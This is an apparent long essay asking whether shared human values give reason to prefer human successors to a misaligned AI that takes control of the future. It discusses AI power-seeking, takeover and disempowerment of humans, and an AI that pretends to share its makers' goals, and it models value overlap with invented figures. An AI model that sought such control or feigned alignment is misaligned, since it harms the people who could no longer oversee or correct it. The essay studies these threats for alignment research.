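# Do shared human values give a reason to prefer human successors to misaligned AI?

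## The question and the argument in outline

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry that AI systems might take control of the world from humans. Most assume that this would be worse than leaving even fairly flawed humans in control. That assumption needs a defence, since the human record includes slavery, genocide and the industrial farming of animals. One defence appeals to shared values. Humans tend to care about one another, and an AI with the wrong goals probably would not care about anyone.

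The comparison is between human successors and a misaligned AI, where a *successor* is whoever controls the long-run future after the people now in charge. The human successors could be all of humanity acting through common institutions, a single country, a small group that has seized power, or the descendants of any of these. The period in question is very long, and the resources may include other stars and galaxies as well as the Earth.

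AI will probably do much of the work in either case, so human control includes control through aligned AI that acts for humans. If a government hands its economy to AI systems that faithfully pursue what its citizens want, humans still control the future in the relevant sense, much as the owner of a house still controls it after hiring a builder.

*AI takeover* here means an outcome in which AI systems, not humans, decide how the world's resources are used. This is close to what Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, calls disenfranchisement, a loss of human influence over civilisation that would rule out every process in which humans play a central part, from democratic consultation to the whims of a single dictator. Bales keeps the word "takeover" for cases where AI systems actively seize power. The manner of the transfer matters less for a comparison of successors, since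 a slow handover that nobody resisted would raise the same question.

### What a misaligned AI is

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not endorse. Developers could build one by accident because they do not write a modern system's goals into it line by line. They train it, adjusting it repeatedly until its behaviour scores well on the tasks they have chosen. Quite different goals can produce the same good behaviour on those tasks, so developers cannot tell from the scores which of those goals the system has.

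The problem arises when the system later has options it never had in training. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay critical of the most pessimistic forecasts, repeats an example from the pessimists. Suppose a powerful AI would rather have puppets around than people. Rewards during training could not have discouraged this preference, because the AI never had the option of replacing people with puppets. The essay accepts that the argument has some force but denies that it supports its proponents' level of confidence.

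The usual explanation for why such a system would seek control, which Bales sketches, is that money, computing power and technology help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals may all try to acquire them. Bales himself guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* defends the much stronger claim that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The comparison of successors does not depend on who is right, because the question is whether one should prefer some humans or a misaligned AI if control goes to one or the other.

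### The premises

The argument from shared values runs as follows.

1. Most humans care to some degree about the welfare of others for its own sake.
2. So a future run by other humans would contain much that any one human values.
3. Much human cruelty and neglect comes from error, and reflection could correct it.
4. A misaligned AI's goals are unlikely to include concern for the welfare of others.
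5. The values of whoever is in control largely decide how resources are used.

**Conclusion:** there is a reason, not necessarily a decisive one, to prefer human successors to a misaligned AI.

The argument requires concern for others that lasts even when they have nothing left to offer. It therefore depends on *terminal values*, which are things wanted for their own sake and not as a means to something else. A shopkeeper who is kind to customers only because kindness brings them back has no reason to be kind once they run out of money. An AI might likewise treat humans well for as long as it needs their labour or cooperation, but a successor that controlled the far future would eventually need neither.

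*Concern for others* is wanting them to fare well for their own sake. It does not strictly require *empathy*, which is feeling something like what another being feels because that being feels it. A surgeon may feel none of a patient's pain and still want very badly for the patient to recover. So evidence that an AI lacks human feelings would not settle whether it lacks concern, just as evidence that humans feel each other's pain would not settle how much they want to do about it.

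The step from the first premise to the second works only where people want the same thing. Suppose Anna and Ben both want people in general to live well. Then Anna gets some of what she wants if Ben runs the future. But if each wants only their own comfort, Ben's success is worth nothing to Anna, even though their psychology is still nearly identical. The argument therefore depends on how good one agent's preferred future is by another's standards, which is a matter of degree, and similar minds are not enough to establish this.

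The third premise answers the obvious objection from history. *Reflection* means revising one's values after learning the facts, correcting errors of reasoning and hearing the arguments. A farmer who treats pigs as machines because he believes they feel nothing may change how he treats them when he learns otherwise. If much of the cruelty in human history rests on similar mistakes, that history is a poor guide to what humans would do with a long time to think. But the humans in control have to actually reflect, and a dictator surrounded by flatterers may never do so. It is also not obvious that reflection would remedy cruelty that is the aim rather than the by-product of a mistake. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, mention sociopaths and sadists as grounds for doubting that AI should be aligned with human preferences. Their point is consistent with the first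 premise, which covers only most humans, and it is one reason the conclusion is hedged.

The fourth premise, about the goals of a misaligned AI, does not follow from the definition of misalignment. If a system's makers wanted it to obey instructions, but it disobeyed them because it cared so much about the welfare of all sentient beings, it would be misaligned despite its concern for others. The premise therefore depends on which goals a system is likely to acquire when training fails to produce the intended ones. Pessimists think that concern for others makes up only a small part of a very large space of possible goals. Bales lists several ways this could be wrong. Developers might have enough control, though imperfect, to secure a minimum of respect for humans. Training might instil firm restrictions on harming people. Language models might make it easier to give a system desirable goals.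 Any system clever enough to seize power might also be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Bales sets these possibilities aside without refuting them. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett suspects that the pessimistic view owes much to the stereotype of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

The remaining premise, about control, is appealing because good things rarely come about on a large scale by accident. A successor that wants happy beings will make far more of them than one that makes only about as many as it needs to produce something else. Bales gives a more everyday version, observing that people who care whether humanity continues to exist make many of today's decisions, and that this safeguard would vanish if AI systems unconcerned with human flourishing made them instead.

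But control may be incomplete. Rival states or rival AI systems may have to spend most of their resources on defence and growth, whatever they value. The harder they compete, the less their values affect the outcome, and the less it matters whether they are human. The premise is most plausible when one actor or a stable coalition has no serious rival.

### Other reasons to prefer humans

People who would rather not hand the world to an AI often have reasons other than shared values. Three such reasons could each hold even if the argument from shared values failed.

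One is loyalty to one's species. The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended it in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death, and Grau (2016) sets out his reasoning in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Williams held that there is no cosmic point of view from which human beings matter more than other creatures. They matter more *to us*, and he thought that this was enough. Critics reply that species membership is a mere biological fact, and that some property like sentience or rationality should count instead. Williams asked why those properties should count. If they count because they matter to us, then being human counts too. If the critic says they are simply better, the critic has brought back the cosmic point of view.

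Williams then imagined aliens who are smarter and better than humans, and who conclude that the universe would improve if they removed either human prejudices or the humans themselves. On whether the humans should go along with this, he wrote that only one question is left at that point: "Which side are you on?" (quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*, 2011). He compared resisting the aliens to a people defending its culture against another that wants to absorb it.

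Others use an analogy with family. Most parents would refuse to swap their children for kinder and cleverer strangers, and would not feel any need to justify refusing. On this view, people who welcome replacement by superior machines are asking humanity to make the same swap. People who hold this view can still accept a great deal of change, as long as it is gradual and each generation endorses the next.

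The bioethicist Julian Savulescu, whose criticisms Grau discusses, argues that a racist could treat race as a basic reason, needing no further justification, just as Williams treats humanity. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have in fact worked, and never claimed that the difference between them proved his own attitude innocent. *Bernard Williams A Reminiscence*, a memoir by a critic of the essay, objects that loyalty to one's kind cannot plausibly justify the range of practices towards animals that Williams presumably wanted to defend. Grau's own claim is modest enough to withstand much of this criticism. He finds the case against factory farming "utterly convincing", and holds only that being human can be one legitimate consideration among others, without trying to say how much weight it has.

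The alien case also shows that species loyalty and the argument from shared values can support different conclusions. If the aliens are kinder than humans, loyalty is still a reason to resist them. The argument from shared values gives no such reason, and may even favour the aliens, because it supports preferring humans only on the grounds that they are more likely to care about others. Someone who agrees with Savulescu can reject species loyalty as a prejudice and still accept the argument from shared values in full, since that argument is based on welfare rather than species membership.

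Doubt about whether AI systems are conscious is a separate issue. Many philosophers hold that a being matters morally for its own sake only if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. On this view, if AI systems have no such experiences, a universe that contained only AI systems would contain nobody whose life could go well. A rival view is that having preferences may be enough to merit moral concern. *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI systems* describes a thought experiment about an AI with a robot body that could take over a podcast host's life, including his friends, his work and every appearance of his emotions. It is hard to be sure that such an AI would not matter morally.

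The argument from shared values concerns the goals of whoever runs the future. Whether AIs would be conscious is a separate question, about the future's inhabitants. An AI without any inner life could in principle fill the galaxy with flourishing people if that was its goal, and a conscious AI could fill it with misery.

Finally, a violent takeover would wrong people who are alive now. Bales separates several harms: AI systems might force people to act against their will (domination), take away their ability to secure food, shelter and a meaningful life (incapacitation), or kill everyone. These are strong reasons to prevent a takeover, but they are also reasons against human coups and wars of conquest. They would not apply if control passed peacefully over two centuries to machines that left the last humans comfortable. The argument from shared values applies equally to the peaceful and violent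 cases.

### What makes a good successor

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition that makes such comparisons more exact. An AI is a *good successor* if one would prefer giving it control of the world to accepting a gamble with a 10% chance of human extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. Put the value of extinction at 0 and the value of a future with aligned AI at 1. The gamble is then worth

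0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9,

so, for someone who goes by expected value, a good successor is one whose future is worth more than nine tenths of the future with aligned AI. (Extinction need not be worth exactly 0. Another intelligent species might arise later and do something worthwhile with the resources.) *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a later commentary, notes that Christiano gave little support for choosing 10%.

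This standard is high, and many human successors would also fail to meet it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the future is worth 0.5 under a mediocre human regime and 0.2 under a misaligned AI. Neither is a good successor, but there is still a clear reason to prefer the regime. Under a sadistic dictator, the value might fall below 0.2, or even below zero, and the preference would reverse. Showing that a misaligned AI is not a good successor is therefore not enough to justify preferring human ones. The argument must also show that the human successors would be better.

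Christiano also distinguished two properties that people often confuse when arguing about AI successors. An AI might be a *moral patient*, a being whose welfare matters for its own sake. It might also have good preferences, meaning that the world would go well if it got what it wanted. A being can have the first property without the second. A sadist, for example, can suffer and nobody should torture him, but it would be a terrible mistake to put him in charge. Christiano feared that compassionate people would argue for the welfare of AI systems and, without noticing, end up arguing that whatever those systems choose to do is fine.

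Although the two are distinct, they are connected in practice. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and leaving them unaligned and dangerous. Dale and Saad raise the related worry that aligning such systems might itself violate their rights. So a misaligned AI could have a serious moral complaint against its makers. That would be a reason to treat it better, but we still wouldn't know what it would do with the galaxy.

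## What overlap between values means and how much of it is needed

A comparison between human successors and a misaligned AI needs a common scale for the futures they would produce. Take two agents, i and j, and rate possible futures by i's standards. Give an empty universe a score of 0, and give the best future that i could realistically hope for a score of 1. Suppose that j, with complete control, would bring about the future F(j). The *value overlap* of j for i is the score that i gives to that future:

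overlap of j for i = V_i(F(j)),

where V_i is i's way of scoring futures. If the overlap is 1, i loses nothing by handing the world to j. If it is 0, i might as well hand it to nobody.

Scores between 0 and 1 are defined using gambles, as in Christiano's test for a good successor and in Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought. An overlap of 0.3 means that i is indifferent between letting j run the future and a gamble with a 30% chance of i's own best future and a 70% chance of an empty universe.

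A future that scores low on this scale need not be barren. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse points out that even our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

Overlap need not be mutual. Suppose Anna wants everyone to live well, while Ben wants everyone to live well within his religion and thinks a life outside it is worthless. Anna may give Ben's future a score of 0.9, while Ben scores hers near 0. Overlap can also be negative. Anna would give a negative score to a future in which someone filled the galaxy with torture chambers, because she would rather the galaxy stayed empty.

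The scale does not work for someone who cares only about preventing suffering. This person thinks an empty universe is perfect, so 0 and 1 are the same point. A galaxy of paperclips would suit them at least as well as any human utopia. The argument from shared values can persuade only people who think a good future is better than none.

### Similar people who want incompatible things

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay *An even deeper atheism*, imagines two people, Bob and Sally, who each want good things only for themselves. However alike they are, if Bob gets the galaxy, the outcome has zero overlap with what Sally values, just as it would if a paperclip machine got it.

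But their preferences are *indexical*, meaning that each refers to the person who holds it. Few people are as selfish as Bob, though many, as Carlsmith observes, want pleasure and status first for themselves, then for their families, then for their communities. Two loving fathers or two patriots can therefore have a weaker form of the conflict between Bob and Sally.

The result changes if the judge is Carol, who is impartial and cares about everyone's welfare equally. Bob's galaxy contains at least one very happy man, and probably some friends and lovers who live pleasantly because Bob likes company. Carol gives it a score above 0, though a low one considering the resources it used. So a human egoist's future can be worthless to another egoist but worth something to an impartial judge, because what he wants for himself is the kind of thing the judge wants for everyone. A claim about how much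 human values overlap therefore means little unless we know who is judging.

### Shared aims and respect for other people's aims

There are two ways in which j's future might be good by i's standards. They might both want the same things to exist, such as happy children or great music. Or j might want something else entirely but leave i room to pursue her own aims, because j gives weight to what she wants. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith calls the second disposition niceness. (Clippy is a nickname for the imaginary AI that wants only paperclips.)

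Sharing an aim does not guarantee this kind of respect. Carlsmith points out that classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would in theory have a reason to take everybody apart too if they had enough power, because human bodies are an inefficient way of turning matter into pleasure. A utilitarian successor could have a high overlap for Carol and still kill her.

Respect can also exist without a shared aim. Carlsmith imagines a sect whose members are kind and scrupulously law-abiding but want to spend their own money on paperclips. By ordinary liberal standards, this is nobody else's business. In a further version of the case, the members are unusually productive and over some decades come to own most of the world by fair means. They never harm anyone, and other people keep secure plots that are very large by today's standards, but nearly everything else in the reachable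 universe becomes paperclips.

Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of catastrophe from the sect murdering its neighbours. The size of the waste depends on what the judge wants. Suppose Anna's plot contains a billionth of all resources. If she mainly wants a good life for herself and her family, the plot may give her almost everything she wants, and the sect's overlap for her is close to 1. If she wants as many flourishing lives as possible, and twice the resources would mean twice the value, the sect's overlap for her is about one billionth.

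The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people worry too much about shared values. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* he points to trade, contracts, law and treaties, which already keep the peace among strangers who look and act differently. In *Prefer Law To Values* he says that while robots are not vastly more capable than humans, we should want them to be productive and law-abiding. For a time when robots far surpass us, he compares choosing robots to choosing a country to retire in, in a passage quoted on the Foresight Institute's website. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need a country that respects their property. On this view, humans could live comfortably on their "retirement income" and watch a strange and prosperous world.

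This is a good answer for someone who wants a comfortable life, but it offers much less to someone who cares what happens in the rest of the universe. It also assumes that the law will still hold. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, thinks Hanson takes too much for granted here, since legal and social incentives might not protect humans once AI systems have most of the hard power. A powerful successor would then respect human property only if it wanted to, so the outcome would again depend on its values.

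Respect also has limits as a basis for a good future. Carlsmith rejects the view that one should simply satisfy all preferences, partly because some belong to sadists. He also notes that love, joy and even consciousness could disappear from a world that honoured property rights and passed its laws democratically, so keeping them requires somebody with power to want them.

### A worked example

Suppose that a human ruler gains control of all resources. He spends 60% on private comfort, 30% on general welfare and 10% on punishing his enemies. Carol values a unit of resources at 1 when it goes to general welfare and at −1 when it goes to punishment. She values private comfort at only 0.2 per unit, because a thousandth palace adds little to anyone's happiness. The ruler's overlap for Carol is

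0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.12 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.32.

A misaligned AI spends 5% on general welfare, perhaps because a trace of its training survived, and the rest on things that Carol thinks are worth nothing. Its overlap for her is

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05.

Carol prefers the ruler, even though he spends 70% of everything on himself and his grudges. These figures are invented to show how the calculation works, but the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has offered estimates for a similar comparison.

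Changing one figure at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Change to the example | Ruler | AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Private comfort is worth nothing | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Punishment counts four times as heavily | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Ruler spends 10% on welfare and 30% on punishment | −0.08 | 0.05 |
| AI spends 40% on general welfare | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The ruler's selfishness does surprisingly little harm to his score. Even if Carol sees no value at all in his comfort, he is still four times as good as the AI, because the 30% that he spends on others is six times what the AI spends. His cruelty matters far more. Let each unit of comfort be worth c and each unit of punishment −p. The ruler beats the AI as long as

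0.6c + 0.3 − 0.1p > 0.05, which means p < 2.5 + 6c.

With c at 0.2, the limit is 3.7. Some people think the worst suffering is far more than 3.7 times as bad as ordinary happiness is good. If the ruler's prisons produce such suffering, these people should prefer the AI.

The example also assumes that value grows in proportion to resources. Some people think goodness has a ceiling, so that beyond some point more flourishing adds almost nothing. If spending 5% of all resources well is enough to reach that ceiling, the AI's slight benevolence earns it the maximum score of 1. The ruler reaches the ceiling too, but he also runs his prisons. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the more natural version of this view counts good and bad things separately, each with its own limit, and then adds them. If 5% spent on cruelty is enough to do the maximum damage, the ruler's total is 1 − 1 = 0. On this view,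 it matters most that a successor does nothing terrible, and an indifferent AI might do better than an ordinary human.

### How fragile value might be

In the example, Carol adds up the worth of each part of a future, and no part's worth depends on the others. Many people who fear misaligned AI instead believe in the *fragility of value*, the claim that a future built on slightly wrong values would lose nearly all its worth.

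The best-known defence is *Value is Fragile*, published in 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk. He imagines minds that lack a single human value. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. A mind that valued feelings but not what they are about might spend eternity feeling that it had made a discovery or helped a friend, without ever doing either. A mind that did not value conscious experience might make real discoveries, but nobody would be there to enjoy them. He thinks each of these futures would be almost worthless. He claims that several values, though not necessarily all, are essential in this way.

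Yudkowsky says he would welcome a galaxy full of creatures whose pleasures and projects he could not begin to understand, but he argues that even such a galaxy will not come about unless something wants it to. He does not expect boredom to be universal, even though every intelligent creature needs to explore. He thinks most possible minds would explore only as much as was useful, then stick to the best option they had found. In his view, the human wish for novelty for its own sake is an accident of evolution.

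Carlsmith finds a more general argument behind these examples in a strong form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Suppose a school pays its teachers by test scores. Scores and learning usually rise together, but a teacher who will do anything for higher scores drills her pupils on old exam papers, and they learn less. The harder she tries to raise scores, the less they reflect learning. In the same way, an agent with slightly wrong values might act much as it would with the right ones in ordinary situations, but quite differently if it were able to rearrange a galaxy.

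Human moral theories seem to agree in ordinary cases and diverge in extreme ones. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares them to train lines that share a track through the city and then branch off to different suburbs. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Alexander jokes that, taken to extremes, utilitarians would tile the universe with rats on heroin, while believers would put people in giant cubes of semiprecious stone to sing to God. Carlsmith does not think the general argument is airtight. It still needs an account of when and why two sets of values stop agreeing.

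Moorhouse and MacAskill give a different reason for thinking that great futures are rare. They suggest that the value of a future might be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, rather than a sum. Suppose that there are ten factors and that each reaches 80% of its ideal. A world like this sounds good, and the average factor does stand at 80%. But the product is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.107,

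or about 11% of what was possible. They compare this to a person who has good health, good friends and plenty of money, and also severe depression. One problem can take away much of what the other goods would have been worth.

They also consider the case where luck decides the factors. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future has a value of about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48.

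None of this requires an AI takeover. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live free and very happy lives, bargaining has replaced war, and nature flourishes. They then list ways in which even this world might fall far short. It might be tiny compared with what a galaxy could hold, or it might treat digital minds as property. Its people might also be wrong about what makes a life go well, and fill their world with bliss when friendship and achievement are what matter, or the reverse. The people living there might not notice any of these failures.

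The exact numbers from this model are not very reliable. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that with hundreds of factors the average future would be worth about 10^-20 of the best one. With random factors like those above, fewer than seventy would be enough to make the average that low. Nobody knows how many factors there are, and the count depends partly on how finely one divides them. The model also assumes that the factors are independent, but a society careful enough to get one difficult moral question right will probably do better than chance on the next. If all five factors were always equal, the average value would be 1/6, or about 0.17, which is more than five times the figure for independent factors.

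An outcome that is rare among the possibilities can still be likely if someone is aiming for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers wanted to build them. Similarly, a human regime that cared about getting the future right could search for one of the few good outcomes, while an AI that did not care would reach one only by luck.

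Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects to an earlier step in the argument, noting that Yudkowsky's examples all remove a value completely. The same reasoning would show that human faces are fragile, since a face without a nose does not look like a face. But a system trained on thousands of photographs makes small, spread-out mistakes rather than leaving out the nose. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, but nobody now trains an AI from such a list.

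Grace adds that human values span a range. People would probably still differ somewhat after thinking for a very long time, and even one person might reach different values depending on how the thinking went. An AI whose values fall within that range is no worse, on average, than a human successor with somebody else's values. She concludes that the question is how close an AI's values have to be to human ones, and that nobody knows the answer.

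Grace's argument works well against the claim that any error is fatal, but it gives less support to the idea that misaligned AIs will have values close to human values. A system that has learned what people value need not want those things itself, just as a con artist can understand his victim's hopes without wanting them to come true. Grace acknowledges that training might produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share its makers' goals, and that the real goals of such a system could be almost anything.

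### The danger from other humans

If small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, then other humans are dangerous too. Carlsmith develops this objection at length in *An even deeper atheism*. Some of his friends think that a perfect experience repeated forever would be fine, and others would happily live in an illusion. By the standard in Yudkowsky's examples, these people might ruin the universe as thoroughly as a paperclip machine if they still held these views on reflection.

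Carlsmith then asks which part of the argument about AI doesn't apply to humans. Pessimists describe an AI's mind as a messy tangle of drives that could settle into many different goals once it starts to reflect, but human minds are also like this. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering, are often very similar people who read the same blogs. Yet if each group had a galaxy, the classical utilitarians would fill theirs with bliss, while the negative utilitarians may prefer theirs empty. Even two people who want to maximise pleasure might settle on slightly different definitions of it, and each would think the other had wasted everything.

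Taken to its conclusion, the argument from fragility leaves people unable to trust anyone but themselves. They could not trust their future selves either, since a book or a love affair might change their values slightly. Carlsmith imagines someone who decides that only "this precise person-moment" should rule the universe, and finds a second later that it is too late. He does not accept this view, and thinks many humans would bring about something far better than paperclips. But anyone who uses fragility to argue against AI has to explain why the same argument does not apply to other people.

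One explanation is that humans are closer to one another than to an AI because they have similar bodies and brains and learn from overlapping cultures. Carlsmith accepts these similarities but asks how much closeness is enough, since the argument from Goodhart's law includes no stated limit. Another explanation is that humans would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence.

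A better reply is that respect for other people's aims limits the loss. Fragility is most alarming when an agent pursues one set of values and gives no weight to anything else. Suppose two utilitarians disagree about the best kind of pleasure, and whichever wins control sets aside a tenth of the galaxy for the other. If value is proportional to resources, the winner's overlap for the loser is at least 0.1, however different their theories are. An AI could be generous in this way too, so the reply gives a reason to prefer humans only if they are more likely to share.

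Carlsmith emphasises the balance of power. People have always had different values, and they get along partly because nobody has the absolute power to impose their own on everyone else. On this view, much of the danger comes from letting anyone, human or AI, rule without limits. But a balance of power among several AIs would not be enough by itself. If one wants staples and another wants thumbtacks, they may compromise with each other while no one looks after humans. Carlsmith concludes that agents with good values need some of the power, but not necessarily all of it.

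In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett argues that adding powerful agents with different values to the world isn't necessarily bad for those already there. He compares it to population growth. Every newborn has its own values and reduces everyone else's share of power, yet few people would be better off if the Earth had 800 million inhabitants instead of 8 billion. He acknowledges that things could go very badly if the AIs were warlike or banded together against humans.

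The comparison with population growth leaves out whether the newcomers share existing people's values. Suppose that half of all people care about general welfare. If the population doubles and the children resemble their parents, Anna's share of power falls by half, but the share held by people who care about general welfare stays the same. If the newcomers are instead AIs with no such concern, the share held by those people falls to a quarter. Anna might still gain from trading with the AIs, but over the very long run they give her a reason to worry that the children do not.

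### Whether human values will drift anyway

Hanson has another reason for thinking that people single out AI unfairly. Human values have changed a great deal over the centuries. According to Carlsmith, Hanson thinks that most of this change came from competition, chance and new technology, with rational argument playing a small part, and he expects it to continue. Humans ten generations from now might have values that we would find very strange, even if nobody built another AI. Lantz recounts in *Tales from the Drift Wars* that Hanson has held a series of conversations in which he tries to present the fear of AI as part of a wider fear of changing values.

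If he is right, human successors would also produce a future far from what anyone alive now wants. The advantage of keeping humans in control might then shrink to almost nothing over a million years.

Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to make their descendants more like themselves. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost any creature is glad of whatever process gave it its values. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that we had not interfered. The right test is whether the Greeks would, on reflection, be glad of how their descendants' values changed. Perhaps Aristotle, after hearing the arguments against slavery, would agree that its abolition was an improvement, in which case the change was not a loss by his own standards. If he would still be horrified, and we expect to be just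 as horrified by our descendants, it is hard to see why the Greek example should reassure us.

*Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* similarly objects that earlier humans do not endorse this kind of drift. A person who learns that her savings are losing value to inflation looks for a better account rather than concluding that she may as well be robbed. Carlsmith likewise concludes that if drift really would make the human future worthless, people who care about the future have a reason to influence the values of later humans as well as those of AIs. This can sound tyrannical, and he shares the unease, but he notes that shaping which people will exist is different from brainwashing people who already do.

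Drift in human values weakens the argument from shared values only if people lose the values the argument depends on. Tastes in music, ideas about honour and beliefs about the gods can change while people go on caring whether others suffer. As long as successors still have human bodies and raise human children, biology may also limit how far their values drift. Those limits need not apply to AIs or to descendants who redesign their own minds.

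Hanson also expects the AIs to be less alien than pessimists fear, because companies will design them to fill roles that humans now fill. Carlsmith objects that an AI could fit well into the human economy without having human values, just as a foreign agent can be an excellent civil servant.

### How much fragility the argument can tolerate

A simple model shows how the strength of the argument depends on fragility. It assumes that each step away from Anna's values keeps a fraction r of the remaining value, so a successor d steps away has an overlap of r^d for Anna. If a typical human successor is one step away and a misaligned AI is five steps away (invented distances), the strength of her reason to prefer the human is r − r^5.

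| Value kept per step (r) | Human successor | Misaligned AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

There is little reason to prefer humans when value is very robust (the first row), because the AI's future is nearly as good as the human one, or when value is very fragile (the last row), because the human future is nearly as bad as the AI's. The argument for preferring humans is strongest in between, where r is about two thirds.

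In the last row, the human future is still a hundred million times as good as the AI's, so Anna would choose it if those were her only options. But she would rather take a 2% chance of ruling the universe herself, with extinction if she failed, because that gamble is worth 0.02 to her and the human successor is worth only 0.01. A person who believed value was this fragile would have little reason to cooperate with anybody. Few people think about their fellow humans in this way, which is some evidence that few of them believe it.

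The distances matter as much as the fragility. If Grace is right that training might leave an AI close to human values, the AI could be two steps away instead of five. With r at 0.67, the AI's score would then rise from 0.14 to 0.45, and the human successor's advantage would fall from 0.53 to 0.22. If the AI were only one step away, the advantage would vanish, and shared values would give no reason to prefer the human.

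The model also has no negative scores, which favours the human successor. Distance can measure how much of what Anna wants is missing from a future, but not how much of what she hates is in it. A ruler might agree with her about art, freedom and happiness, but also want an eternal prison for his enemies. By most measures his values would be much closer to hers than any AI's, yet she might prefer an empty universe to the one he would create.

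## Evidence that people share a concern for one another

The argument from shared values starts from the psychological claim that most humans care to some degree about the welfare of others for its own sake. Researchers have tested this by asking people what they value, reading anthropologists' accounts of different societies, and seeing whether people will give something up to help a stranger. None of these methods reveals a motive directly. Someone who gives money to a stranger may care about the stranger, but may also want to look generous or be doing what they think the experimenter expects.

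A successor who is kind only to people close to him would also do little for Anna. She will not be a friend or relative of whoever controls the long-run future, and almost no one living in it will be either.

### What people say they value

In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) combined surveys from 63 nations. Each respondent rated more than fifty values as guiding principles in their own life, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). They grouped most of these values into ten types. The surveys covered representative or nearly representative samples of adults from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations, and about 19,000 students from 54. The table gives average ratings for six of the ten types, adjusted for national differences in how people use the scale.

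| Type of value | Adults | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Power | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

Benevolence ranked first and power last in all three groups. The order was also much the same across countries. Among the 13 adult samples, the median correlation between one nation's ratings and the average of the others was 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

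This looks like excellent news for the premise, but benevolence has a narrow meaning here. It covers the welfare of people with whom one is in frequent personal contact. A high rating for it may therefore express only an indexical preference, which creates little overlap between strangers. The argument needs something closer to what Schwartz and Bardi call universalism, which covers the welfare of all people and of nature. Universalism ranks second or third, not far behind. (It is an imperfect measure of concern for others, since it also includes items such as wisdom and a world of beauty.)

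Schwartz and Bardi suggest a reason for the gap. Families and other small groups cannot function unless their members help each other, so every society teaches benevolence early and often. Concern for outsiders becomes useful mainly when people have to deal with them, at school or at work, and it might even weaken a group's solidarity during conflict with another group.

The ranking has exceptions. American students placed universalism seventh, behind achievement and hedonism. Teachers and students in the black African samples put conformity first, and Ugandan students' ratings correlated at only 0.57 with the worldwide average. Some adult samples were also narrow. China's consisted of 208 factory workers in Shanghai, and South Africa's of 249 white employees in Midrand.

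People may only be paying lip service to kindness. Schwartz and Bardi reply that ratings on the same questionnaire predict behaviour, including voting, delinquency and cooperation, in countries from Brazil to China. They also report that in Finland and Israel, people who generally tried to make a good impression did not rate the values as more important than others did. This is decent evidence that differences between people's answers reflect real differences in their values, but weaker evidence that the average rating is accurate. If everybody exaggerated their benevolence by one point, the correlations with behaviour would be the same.

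A ranking also doesn't show what a person would give up. The Global Preference Survey, which Armin Falk and colleagues published in 2018, comes somewhat closer. The researchers asked about 80,000 people in 76 countries, among other things, how much of an unexpected windfall of about 1,000 euros they would donate to a good cause. Answers varied much more within countries than between them, so a person's nationality is a poor guide to their generosity. But the windfall was imaginary, so respondents gave up nothing by giving a generous answer.

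### What societies praise

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) examines whether every society approves of seven kinds of cooperation: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property. It uses ethnographies, the accounts anthropologists write of the peoples they have lived among, rather than surveys, which capture only what individuals tell a researcher.

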